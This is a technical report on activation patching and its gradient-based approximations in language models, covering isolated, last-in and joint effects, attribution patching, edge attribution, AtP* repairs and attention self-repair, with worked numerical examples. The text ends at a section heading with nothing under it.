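# Linear approximations of intervention effects and the axioms for attribution methods

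## Intervention effects and why they are approximated

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of the work begins with localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that matter for a given behaviour. In the standard experiment, activation patching, a researcher runs the network, replaces the value that one part has computed with a value from a different run, and measures how much the output changes. A large network has too many parts to patch each one, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, gradients averaged along a path, or Shapley values (a part's effect averaged over the orders in which the parts could be changed, an idea from game theory). Activation patching can measure several different effects, which do not agree with one another, so researchers need to specify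 which one they are estimating.

The question matters in practice for safety. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), describes a model that refuses a user's request. The cause may be an internal representation of toxicity or the mere mention of a demographic group. The refusal looks the same from outside, but a model that refuses because of toxicity is far more likely to behave safely on new requests.

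### Activation patching

A language model takes in a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and neurons, which work on each position separately. Heads and neurons add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The model then computes a logit, a raw score, for every possible next token. A part's activation is the set of numbers it computes on a given prompt. A component here is any part whose activation a researcher can replace, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a feature learned from activations.

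The experiment needs two prompts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", for which the right next word is "Mary". If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right answer becomes "John". The run on the prompt under study is the clean run, and the run on the altered prompt is the contrasting run. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store its activations.
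2. Run it on the clean prompt and record a metric, a single number read from the output.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored one, let the later layers recompute, and record the metric again.

The component's effect is the change in the metric. The usual metric is the logit difference between the two answers, here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends it also because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely. Probability is a worse metric because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

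Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call activation patching the gold standard. It does measure a real causal effect, but that effect depends on which prompts the researcher chooses to compare. Suppose one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between them finds the components that deal with the person but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing in both runs. The choice of prompts can also reorder a whole ranking of components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The head L5H5 (layer 5, head 5) had the second-largest effect when the contrasting prompt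 used three unrelated names, but dropped out of the top 26 when the contrasting prompt only swapped the names.

The measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. Patching contrasting activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean activations into the contrasting run, as Nanda does, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Unless otherwise stated, patches in this report go from the contrasting run into the clean one. The "true effect" is always relative to the chosen contrasting prompt, metric and direction of patching.

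### The cost of a full sweep

Every patch needs its own forward pass, that is, a fresh run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, illustrate the scale with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. If each neuron at each token position counts as one component, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion components. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) lists 80 layers with 32,768 neurons each, and multiplying these by 1,024 positions gives that figure. Patching every component therefore takes 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts, and a researcher who wants an average effect has to repeat them for every further pair.

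Patching coarser components takes fewer forward passes, but still many. Nanda considers patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads separately at each position of a 100-token prompt. This takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times the compute needed to estimate all the effects from one gradient. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Individually patching all 14,336 neurons in a single layer took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, while the gradient estimate took about 0.3 seconds.

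All of this assumes patching one component at a time. A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, as Mueller and colleagues note for neurons, so testing every subset of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would take roughly 2 × 10⁴³ experiments. Speeding up each run would not make that feasible. The subsets matter because the effects of single patches do not, in general, determine what happens when several components change together.

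### Isolated, last-in and joint effects

For each of N components, the patch direction δᵢ is component i's activation in the contrasting run minus its activation in the clean run. Zhang and colleagues define a function F(t), where t is a list of N numbers, one per component. F(t) is the metric on the clean prompt after the researcher adds tᵢδᵢ to the activation of each component i and lets the later layers recompute. Setting tᵢ = 0 leaves component i unshifted, tᵢ = 1 applies its full patch, and tᵢ = 0.5 applies half of it. F(0) is the metric in the clean run, where every tᵢ is 0, and F(1) is the metric when every tᵢ is 1. The three effects defined next also use vᵢ, the list with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else.

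- The isolated effect of component i is F(vᵢ) − F(0). It is the change from patching component i while all the others receive no patch.
- The last-in effect of component i is F(1) − F(1 − vᵢ). It is the change from patching component i after all the others.
- The joint effect is F(1) − F(0), the change from patching all N components together.

These are answers to different causal questions, and none is a better or worse measurement of another. If F were a sum of one term per component, the isolated and last-in effects would be equal and add up to the joint effect. Any departure from this is due to interaction, meaning that one component's effect depends on whether others are patched. For two components, the interaction is F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0). This equals the joint effect minus the two isolated effects, and also the last-in effect of either component minus its isolated effect.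 Measuring the interaction takes four runs, and patching the components one at a time provides only three of them.

One technical point affects how to read F(1). The shifts are additive, so trouble arises when one component feeds another. Suppose head B copies head A, and both have activation 0 in the clean run and 1 in the contrasting run. Shifting A by 1 makes B recompute to 1, and B's own shift then takes it to 2, a value that neither run contains. Overwriting both activations would have left B at 1. Neurons within a single layer do not feed one another, so there the two procedures agree. Even then F(1) need not equal the metric of the contrasting run, since the difference between the prompts may also reach the output by routes outside the chosen components. (Whether such patches leave the network in a state that no prompt would produce is a separate worry, and one for an auditor.)

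### Two running examples

Two functions of two components show how much the effects can differ. In both, t₁ and t₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the metric F is scaled to equal 0 when nothing is patched and 1 when everything is patched. The first function, the product, is F = t₁²t₂. The second, the backup, is F = t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂.

| | Product: t₁²t₂ | Backup: t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated effects of components 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
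| Last-in effects of components 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

For the product, patching either component alone leaves the metric at 0, since F(1,0) = F(0,1) = 0. The metric changes only when both are patched. For the backup, either patch alone raises the metric to 1, and adding the other has no further effect. The isolated effects therefore sum to 0 in the product and 2 in the backup, although the joint effect is 1 in both.

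The square in the product does not affect these numbers, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but it does affect values between the endpoints. With both components half patched, F is 1/8. Completing the patch of component 1 raises F to 1/2, while completing the patch of component 2 raises it only to 1/4. Methods that use gradients can detect this difference, unlike experiments with full patches.

The backup function gets its name from one direction of patching. When either of two components can sustain a behaviour without the other, patching clean activations into the contrasting run at either component restores the behaviour, which is the pattern of the backup function. In the other direction, patching contrasting activations into the clean run at one component does nothing while the other still works. The behaviour fails only when both are patched, which is the pattern of the product. The same pair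 therefore gives a different function in each direction, and the isolated effects in one direction are, apart from sign, the last-in effects in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If the components work like an OR gate, single patches into the clean run find neither. If they work like an AND gate, where the behaviour needs both, single patches into the contrasting run find neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) turns this observation into a formal result and adds that when contributions simply add up, either direction finds all the components.

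Philosophers call the redundant case overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for an effect. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that testing whether the effect would have occurred without a given cause will systematically miss such causes.

### Interaction in a real network

The best-studied case is the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary, a set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues identified in 2022. Some of them, the name mover heads, copy the right name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that putting the clean activation of one name mover, L9H9, into the contrasting run raises the logit difference by 2.58, the largest such effect of any head. Putting its contrasting activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect in that direction. Another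 head, L10H2, acts as a backup, and its effect rises from 0.05 in the intact model to 0.31 once the name movers have been patched.

The effects of patching groups of heads don't add up either. Patching the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowers it by 1.44, but patching all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. Patching the 118 heads after the circuit therefore raises the logit difference by 1.08, so their last-in effect has the opposite sign from their isolated effect. This change of sign can't be predicted from the isolated effects.

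Redundancy in real models is seldom as complete as in the product, so isolated effects tend to shrink rather than vanish. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss. Interaction can also be small. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether a name mover head's effect changes when an upstream head that feeds it is altered. With the name mover's own output held fixed, its effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory, and it required joint patches. Low interaction in one circuit can't be assumed to hold in another, because the agreement between the two directions of patching varies widely across tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ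 by a single word, and of 0.10 for a task about comparing years in GPT-2 XL.

### Slopes in place of experiments

The low-compute estimates all start from the derivative. When every component but one is held fixed, F is a curve in a single variable. The derivative at a point is the curve's slope there, which is how fast the metric changes per unit of patch when the patch is very small. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each component. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training neural networks practical, computes the whole list in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. The estimates therefore don't need a separate run for each component.

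A first-order Taylor approximation estimates the change along a curve as the slope at the starting point times the distance moved. This is exact if the curve is a straight line. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, and so how strongly the curve bends. Adding half the second derivative at the starting point times the square of the distance gives the second-order approximation, which is exact for a parabola.

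With t₂ fixed at 1, the product is F = t₁². The slope at t₁ = 0 is 0, so the first-order estimate of the change in F as t₁ goes from 0 to 1 is 0, but the true change is 1. The second derivative is a constant 2, so the second-order term is ½ · 2 · 1² = 1, and adding it recovers the true change exactly. In a network the curve is rarely a parabola, so the second-order estimate usually has some error too, but Zhang and Wang identify the same term, the second derivative along the patch, as the leading part of the first-order estimate's error.

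Attribution patching, the simplest of the gradient methods, applies the straight-line estimate to every component at once, using slopes taken at the clean run. It therefore estimates the isolated effect, F(vᵢ) − F(0). For the product, even a perfect estimate would be zero for both components, although their joint effect is 1.

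## The gradient estimate and when it is exact

### From a patch to a slope

Suppose a component's activation in the clean run is a list of numbers, a. Patching replaces it with a + δ, where δ is the patch direction. With the prompt and the rest of the model fixed, the metric is a function M of this activation alone. The isolated effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), which attribution patching approximates in three steps.

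1. Apply the patch gradually. Let f(t) = M(a + tδ), so that f(0) is the clean metric and f(1) is the metric after the full patch.
2. Replace the curve f with its tangent at t = 0. The estimated change from t = 0 to t = 1 is then the slope f′(0).
3. Work out that slope with the chain rule. It is the sum, over all the numbers in the activation, of the derivative of the metric with respect to that number times the amount by which the patch changes it.

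The result is the attribution patching formula:

estimated effect = (contrasting activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the metric at the clean activation)

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the clean activation is (1, 3), the contrasting activation is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.1. In the notation of F(t), the estimate is the partial derivative of F with respect to tᵢ at t = 0.

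The formula uses two activations and a gradient for each component. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass from the clean metric gives all the gradients. A single backward pass is enough because all the derivatives are of one number, the metric, in the same unpatched run. Backpropagation starts from the metric and works back through the layers, computing each layer's derivatives from those of the layers above it. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the model's weights, whereas attribution patching uses those with respect to activations. Nanda estimates the total computation at about four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two, however many components there are.

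The score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda warns that scores can be added this way only within a layer. An early head's score already includes its effect through later heads, so adding scores across layers counts some of the effect twice.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over prompts, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of the estimates for individual prompts, so that positive and negative estimates can't cancel. If a component's effect is +1 on one prompt and −1 on another, its contribution is 0 but the estimate is 1, even when the gradient estimate is exact on both prompts.

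### Scoring connections

A ranking of heads doesn't show how the heads are connected. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to connections, a method they call edge attribution patching. An edge runs from one component to a later component that reads its output. Since the residual stream is a running total, the input of a late head B is a sum, and the output of an earlier head A is one term in it. Patching the edge from A to B changes that term only. B receives A's contrasting output, while every other component still receives A's clean output. The estimated effect is:

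(A's contrasting output − A's clean output) · (gradient of the metric with respect to B's input)

The same three passes give both factors. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, but each edge requires only one more dot product. By the chain rule, the signed scores of all the edges leaving A, including the edge directly to the output, add up to A's score, but their measured effects don't have to add up to A's measured effect.

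Syed and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top k as the proposed circuit. They compared the results with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of them, edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an earlier automated method that patches edges one at a time. ACDC did better on the third.

They also point out that some metrics make the method useless. KL divergence, a common choice, measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the clean ones. It is zero in the clean run and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Every edge then gets a score of zero, however large its true effect, so they used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

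### The condition for exactness

The true isolated effect, f(1) − f(0), equals the average slope of f between t = 0 and t = 1. The estimate is the slope at t = 0, so it is exact if and only if the two slopes are equal. They are always equal when f is a straight line. A curve that bends one way and then back can also satisfy this, but only by coincidence. The useful condition is that the metric is linear in the component's own patch direction while the other components stay unpatched.

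Interaction between components does not violate this condition. In the backup function, F = t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂, the slopes with respect to t₁ and t₂ are 1 − t₂ and 1 − t₁. Both equal 1 at the clean run, which matches the isolated effects. The two estimates add up to 2 although the joint effect is 1. This difference is not an approximation error, since exact patching of one component at a time gives the same total. Replacing gradient estimates with measured isolated effects therefore removes the error of the tangent but does not account for interaction.

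The condition does cover everything that happens downstream of the patch. Later layers recompute after a patch, and any bend in their response is a bend in f. Nanda lists five sources of such bends in a transformer:

- the softmax that turns attention scores into weights
- the multiplication of those weights by the information that a head moves
- the activation functions of neurons
- layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream
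- the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities

The logit difference avoids the last of these. Kramár and colleagues used log probability instead, and noted that the logit difference might have favoured attribution patching.

Backup heads in GPT-2 small show how downstream nonlinearity can inflate a gradient estimate. According to Nanda, these heads shift their attention in response to a patch, and the resulting changes largely cancel when the patch is fully applied but not when it is partly applied. The gradient estimate is therefore likely to be large even though the measured effect is small. Nanda regards this error as partly useful because it points to a redundant head.

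The estimate can also depend on where in a computation the researcher patches. A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. Patching the sum and patching the function's output give the same result, but the gradient estimates differ because there is one fewer nonlinearity between the output and the metric. Suppose the function outputs zero for any negative sum and otherwise returns the sum unchanged, and the patch moves the sum from −1 to 1. The slope at −1 is 0, so the estimate from the sum is 0. The output moves from 0 to 1, and if the rest of the network is linear, the estimate from the output is exact. Kramár and colleagues use the output for this reason.

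### Which end to start from

A researcher can also take the gradient at the fully patched state and use it to predict the effect of removing one component's patch. For the product function F = t₁²t₂, the slopes 2t₁t₂ and t₁² equal 2 and 1 at t = (1,1), so the predicted changes are −2 and −1. The true changes are both −1.

| | Product: t₁²t₂ | Backup: t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of patching component 1 or 2, from (0,0) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
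| True effect | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Estimated effect of un-patching component 1 or 2, from (1,1) | −2 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| True effect | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

The prediction for component 2 is correct because the product is linear in t₂ when t₁ is fixed at 1. The prediction for component 1 is twice the true value because it uses the slope of t₁² at t₁ = 1, the steepest point between 0 and 1.

The gradient at the clean run estimates the isolated effect, while the gradient at the fully patched state estimates the last-in effect with the sign reversed. For the backup function, the two estimates differ, but each is correct for the effect it estimates.

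The error also depends on where the slope is taken, even when the question stays the same. In the product with t₂ fixed at 1, the true rise is 1. The slope at the start gives an estimate of 0, the slope at the end gives 2, and the slope halfway gives exactly 1. For any parabola, the estimates from the two ends have equal and opposite errors, and the estimate from the midpoint is exact.

The midpoint is often better for other curves too. If both components of the product move together, F = t³. The slope at the midpoint is 3/4, which is 1/4 too low. The slopes at the two ends are 0 and 3, and their average, 3/2, is 1/2 too high, an error twice as large and opposite in sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives the same factor of −2, to leading order, for the error of base-point gradients on mirrored sets. In its experiments, midpoint gradients also came close to the measured effect at the model's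 readout. The drawback is that each component needs its own forward and backward pass, because the halfway point of each component's patch is a different state of the network.

Published formulas differ in the direction of the patch. Nanda patches clean activations into the contrasting run and takes the gradient there, while Syed and colleagues do the reverse. Either way, the gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch, and the formula has to assume the same replacement value as the experiment it approximates. *FlyHack* (2026) tested edge attribution patching on simulations of a fly's visual system, comparing the scores with experiments that replaced each connection's input with zero, an average value or its value on another stimulus. The scores ranked the important connections highly whichever replacement they assumed, but their sizes were meaningful only for the experiment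 that used the same replacement.

### Small components and whole layers

Nanda argued that the approximation should work well for small components, such as single heads, and badly for large ones, such as the entire residual stream. The simplest reason is that a tangent stays close to its curve only over a short distance.

The running examples suggest another reason why small components satisfy the condition for exactness more easily, which is that their isolated effects leave out interactions that a large patch includes. Merging two components turns the interaction between them into curvature in the merged component. Patching both parts of the backup function as a single component gives F = 2t − t², which has a slope of 2 at the clean run but a true effect of 1. The merged product is t³, which has a slope of 0 there and a true effect of 1. Both merged estimates are therefore wrong, although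 all four estimates for the separate components were exact.

Layer normalisation causes another problem because it rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. Rescaling cancels any change in the stream's length, so the gradient along the stream's direction is zero. A small change perpendicular to the stream passes through almost unaltered.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and a length of 1, and a patch changes it from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Rescaling leaves both vectors unchanged. The tangent leaves out the part of the change that lies along the original direction, so it predicts (1, 1), which adds the new content without removing the old. If the metric is the first coordinate, the true effect is −1 and the estimate is 0. For a small sideways patch, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), the tangent gives (1, 0.1), close to the rescaled result of about (0.995, 0.0995).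 In a real model, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the output of one head is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the stream, so patching it resembles the small patch.

Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small fit this account. The estimates were good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but bad for the residual stream and the first layer of neurons. The residual stream estimates were bad even near the end of the network, where Nanda had expected almost perfect results because little remains except normalisation. The first layer of neurons seems to extend the model's representation of individual tokens. Tokens are discrete, so we have little reason to expect the network to respond smoothly to points between two of them.

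### Agreement with measured effects

Syed and colleagues made an early comparison of attribution patching with individual edge patching in 2023. The task was to complete the documentation of a Python function, and the model was small enough for them to patch each edge individually. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.27, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded from this that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

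The slope alone doesn't show that the estimates are too large. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio here is about 1.02. The estimates and the measured effects were almost equally spread out, and scatter is enough to explain the shallow line. A few outlying edges give better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues moved these edges gradually from their clean to their contrasting activations, the curve flattened, so the slope at the start overestimated the full effect.

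Later measurements broadly support Nanda's expectation about size. Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, using 30 groups of prompts for each of three tasks. The total error of the gradient estimates was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the measured effects.

The estimate can be far less accurate for whole layers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared estimated and measured effects on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts in eight language models, patching the residual stream, the outputs of attention layers and the outputs of neuron layers. For the neuron layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006. The two studies used different models and measures, so we can't attribute the difference in accuracy to component size alone.

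In tests mainly on attention heads, Zhang and Wang found errors between these extremes. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they averaged the error on the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects. The results ran from 7% to 69%. They were between 15% and 22% on sentences with two names, where the contrasting prompt swapped the names, and between 42% and 69% on factual recall, where the contrasting prompt contained a random token.

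The gradient estimate can rank components well and still be inaccurate about the sizes of their effects. Among the circuit benchmarks that Zhang and Wang ranked, Gemma-2-2B on factual recall had the highest rank correlation, 0.72, but its error on the top five components was 52%.

Good agreement in one architecture may not carry over to another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They drew 10,000 time steps at random from LIBERO-10, a set of recorded demonstrations of ten tasks, and altered the instructions in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole text. They then patched activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, just after the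 attention step in layers of the module that generates movements. The metric was the model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement.

Across the layers with measured true effects, the correlation between those effects and the gradient estimates was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The effective sample is much smaller than 10,000 because the comparison uses averages over time steps. The reported p-values imply about 100 data points for GR00T N1.7 and about 60 for π0.5. Even 60 points are enough to make a true correlation near 0.9 very unlikely for π0.5.

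Some of the estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When the altered instruction reversed a direction, such as left for right, the estimates in four layers were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect. These cases don't explain the whole failure, since leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097. The two models also differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this study which difference makes the gradient unreliable.

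Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide the order in which to patch components, starting with the largest. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the other approximations they tried, and it was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. Patching the top candidates shows which of their estimates are too high, but it misses any important component whose estimate is close to zero, because that component comes too late in the order to be patched.

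## Saturation, cancellation and changes to the backward pass

Kramár and colleagues attributed attribution patching's failure to detect some large effects to saturation and cancellation. In saturation, the clean run lies on a flat part of a curve that becomes steep as the activation moves toward its patched value. In cancellation, two effects nearly offset each other, and a slight error in either can wipe out the small total. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) described another cause, in which attention shifts between tokens that carry the same information. Both exact patching and the gradient can miss a component when this happens.

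### Saturated attention

At each position, an attention head computes query, key and value vectors. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of the later one's query and the earlier one's key. For each query, the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

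Suppose a query can attend to only two tokens, and token A's score exceeds token B's by 6. The weight on A is the sigmoid of that gap, 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 0.998. Patching A's key changes the gap from 6 to −2, and the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The sigmoid's slope is the weight times one minus the weight, which is only 0.0025 at a gap of 6. Since the patch changes the gap by −8, the linear estimate is −0.020, about 45 times too small. With more tokens, the curve has the same shape as long as only one key changes.

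The same curve can produce overestimates. If the gap goes from 0 to 8, the slope at the start is 0.25, so the estimate is +2, but the weight can rise by at most 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues found that the linear approximation underestimated many patching effects in the open model Pythia-12B. They prompted the model for the country of a given city, using Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the contrasting one. Many queries and keys ranked far lower by estimated effect than by true effect, and patching them often changed an attention weight substantially. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure in edge attribution patching, where the usual remedy is to average gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does.

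Kramár and colleagues instead compute the softmax exactly and approximate only what comes after it. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the query.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to get the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
3. Combine the contrasting query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights that the patch would produce.
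4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add the products.

The same correction works for keys. In the example, if the metric equals the weight on A, the corrected estimate of −0.878 is exact. More generally, it is exact if the metric is linear in the attention weights along the change that the patch produces. The same reasoning applies to patching a neuron's output instead of the sum that enters its activation function.

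Keys need a shortcut because every later query uses them. Recomputing all the softmaxes separately for each patched key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But patching one key changes only one score per query. The sigmoid gives the new weight on the patched token, and the other weights all scale by the same factor to fill the remainder. This reduces the time to the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

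### Cancellation between paths

A component's output can affect the metric directly through the residual stream, or indirectly through later layers that respond to it. When these two effects nearly cancel, an error that is small compared with either one can be large compared with the total. Suppose the direct effect of a patch is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10% too large for the indirect effect, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If the indirect estimate is 20% too large, the estimated total is 1.00 − 1.08 = −0.08, which has the wrong sign.

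Cancellation could therefore explain the wrong signs that Wulff and Cangelosi found in the robot-control model π0.5. They suggested a threshold or saturation effect. However, on a curve that only rises or only falls, saturation can shrink an estimate but not reverse its sign.

To look for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. In the example above this ratio is 10. Among neurons in Pythia-12B that had any direct effect, the median was 0.77. For three neurons whose effects the gradient had badly underestimated, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two are consistent with indirect effects cancelling much of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

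Their fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value so that it can't respond to the patch. Each pass gives every component a new estimate. GradDrop adds up the absolute values of a component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because the pass that blocks the component's own layer always gives zero.

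Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 leaves the faulty estimate of 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01)/23, or about 0.053. This is only about half the true effect, but five times the original estimate, and it moves the component up the ranking.

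A GradDrop score is useful for ranking but does not estimate the effect, because it has no sign and can be positive when the true effect is zero. In this example, the score would still be 0.043 if the two paths cancelled exactly. GradDrop also needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation.

### The recall test

AtP\* is attribution patching with both repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it in 2024 on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each neuron, or each head's query, key, value and output, as a separate component at every token position.

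The evaluation measured the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects, for many values of K. This includes the compute used to produce the estimates and to patch components in the estimated order until all K have been found. A perfect ranking would require K patches. If the component with the fifth-largest effect ranked 5,000th, verifying the top five would require 5,000 patches. The test therefore penalises severe underestimates heavily, while an overestimate usually adds only one patch.

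Plain attribution patching beat alternatives such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components, and the query and key repair further reduced the compute needed for attention components. GradDrop recovered some neurons that the gradient missed, but its extra backward passes made it look worse on a summary measure that weights small and large values of K, the number of top components to find, equally. The remaining misses were a small minority, since they mattered much less when the target was 90% of the top components instead of all of them.

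The benefit of GradDrop also shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation depends on the pair. They recommend full AtP\* for a single pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the query and key repair for attention components and the plain gradient for neurons. They evaluated how well the methods rank components, but not how close the estimates were to the true effects. They also provide a statistical bound on the effects of components that the ranking misses.

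In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues found almost no gain from AtP\* on neurons in Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the neurons in a layer, patched the highest-ranked ones and kept the plain gradient estimates for the rest. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects.

| Task | Ranked by plain gradient | Ranked by AtP\* |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with two names | 1.292% | 1.286% |
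| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% |

AtP\* took about a second longer per layer. The test covered only GradDrop, because the other repair applies only to queries and keys. GradDrop had little to recover, since verifying effects in the order ranked by the plain gradient already found nearly all of the ten largest.

### Tokens that carry the same information

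Suppose a head can attend to three tokens with scores of 6, 6 and 0. The first two have a value of 1, the third has a value of 0, and the metric is the head's output. The first two tokens receive almost all the weight, so the metric is about 0.999. The table shows what happens when a patch lowers one or both of the high scores to −2.

| Scores lowered | True change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
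| First only | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Second only | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Both | −0.786 | −0.010 |

Lowering one score moves its weight to the other token, which contributes the same value. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They explain the small gradient with a formula for the derivative of the metric with respect to the score of token j:

derivative = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Here sⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and gⱼ is the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight. Raising one token's score takes weight away from the others, so it affects the metric only if some of them contribute differently from that token. If all the tokens with weights above a small threshold ε have the same g, their terms vanish. The remaining terms each contain a weight no larger than ε, so the derivative is small.

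For a patch that changes only one score, the small gradient is accurate because the isolated effect is also small. This is the product pattern, in which only the joint patch has a large effect. The estimate fails for a component that changes both scores, such as the query or an earlier head that feeds it. That component has an isolated effect of −0.786, but its gradient estimate is only −0.010.

The AtP\* repair gives the right answer for the query because it recomputes the softmax with both scores changed. It doesn't help with the earlier head, whose estimate still comes from the ordinary gradient through the softmax. Correcting that estimate requires changing the backward pass.

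Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most influential 1% of attention weights, counting cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. Since they selected the cases using the conditions that predict self-repair, this confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much it distorts a typical ranking.

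### Two ways to rewrite the backward pass

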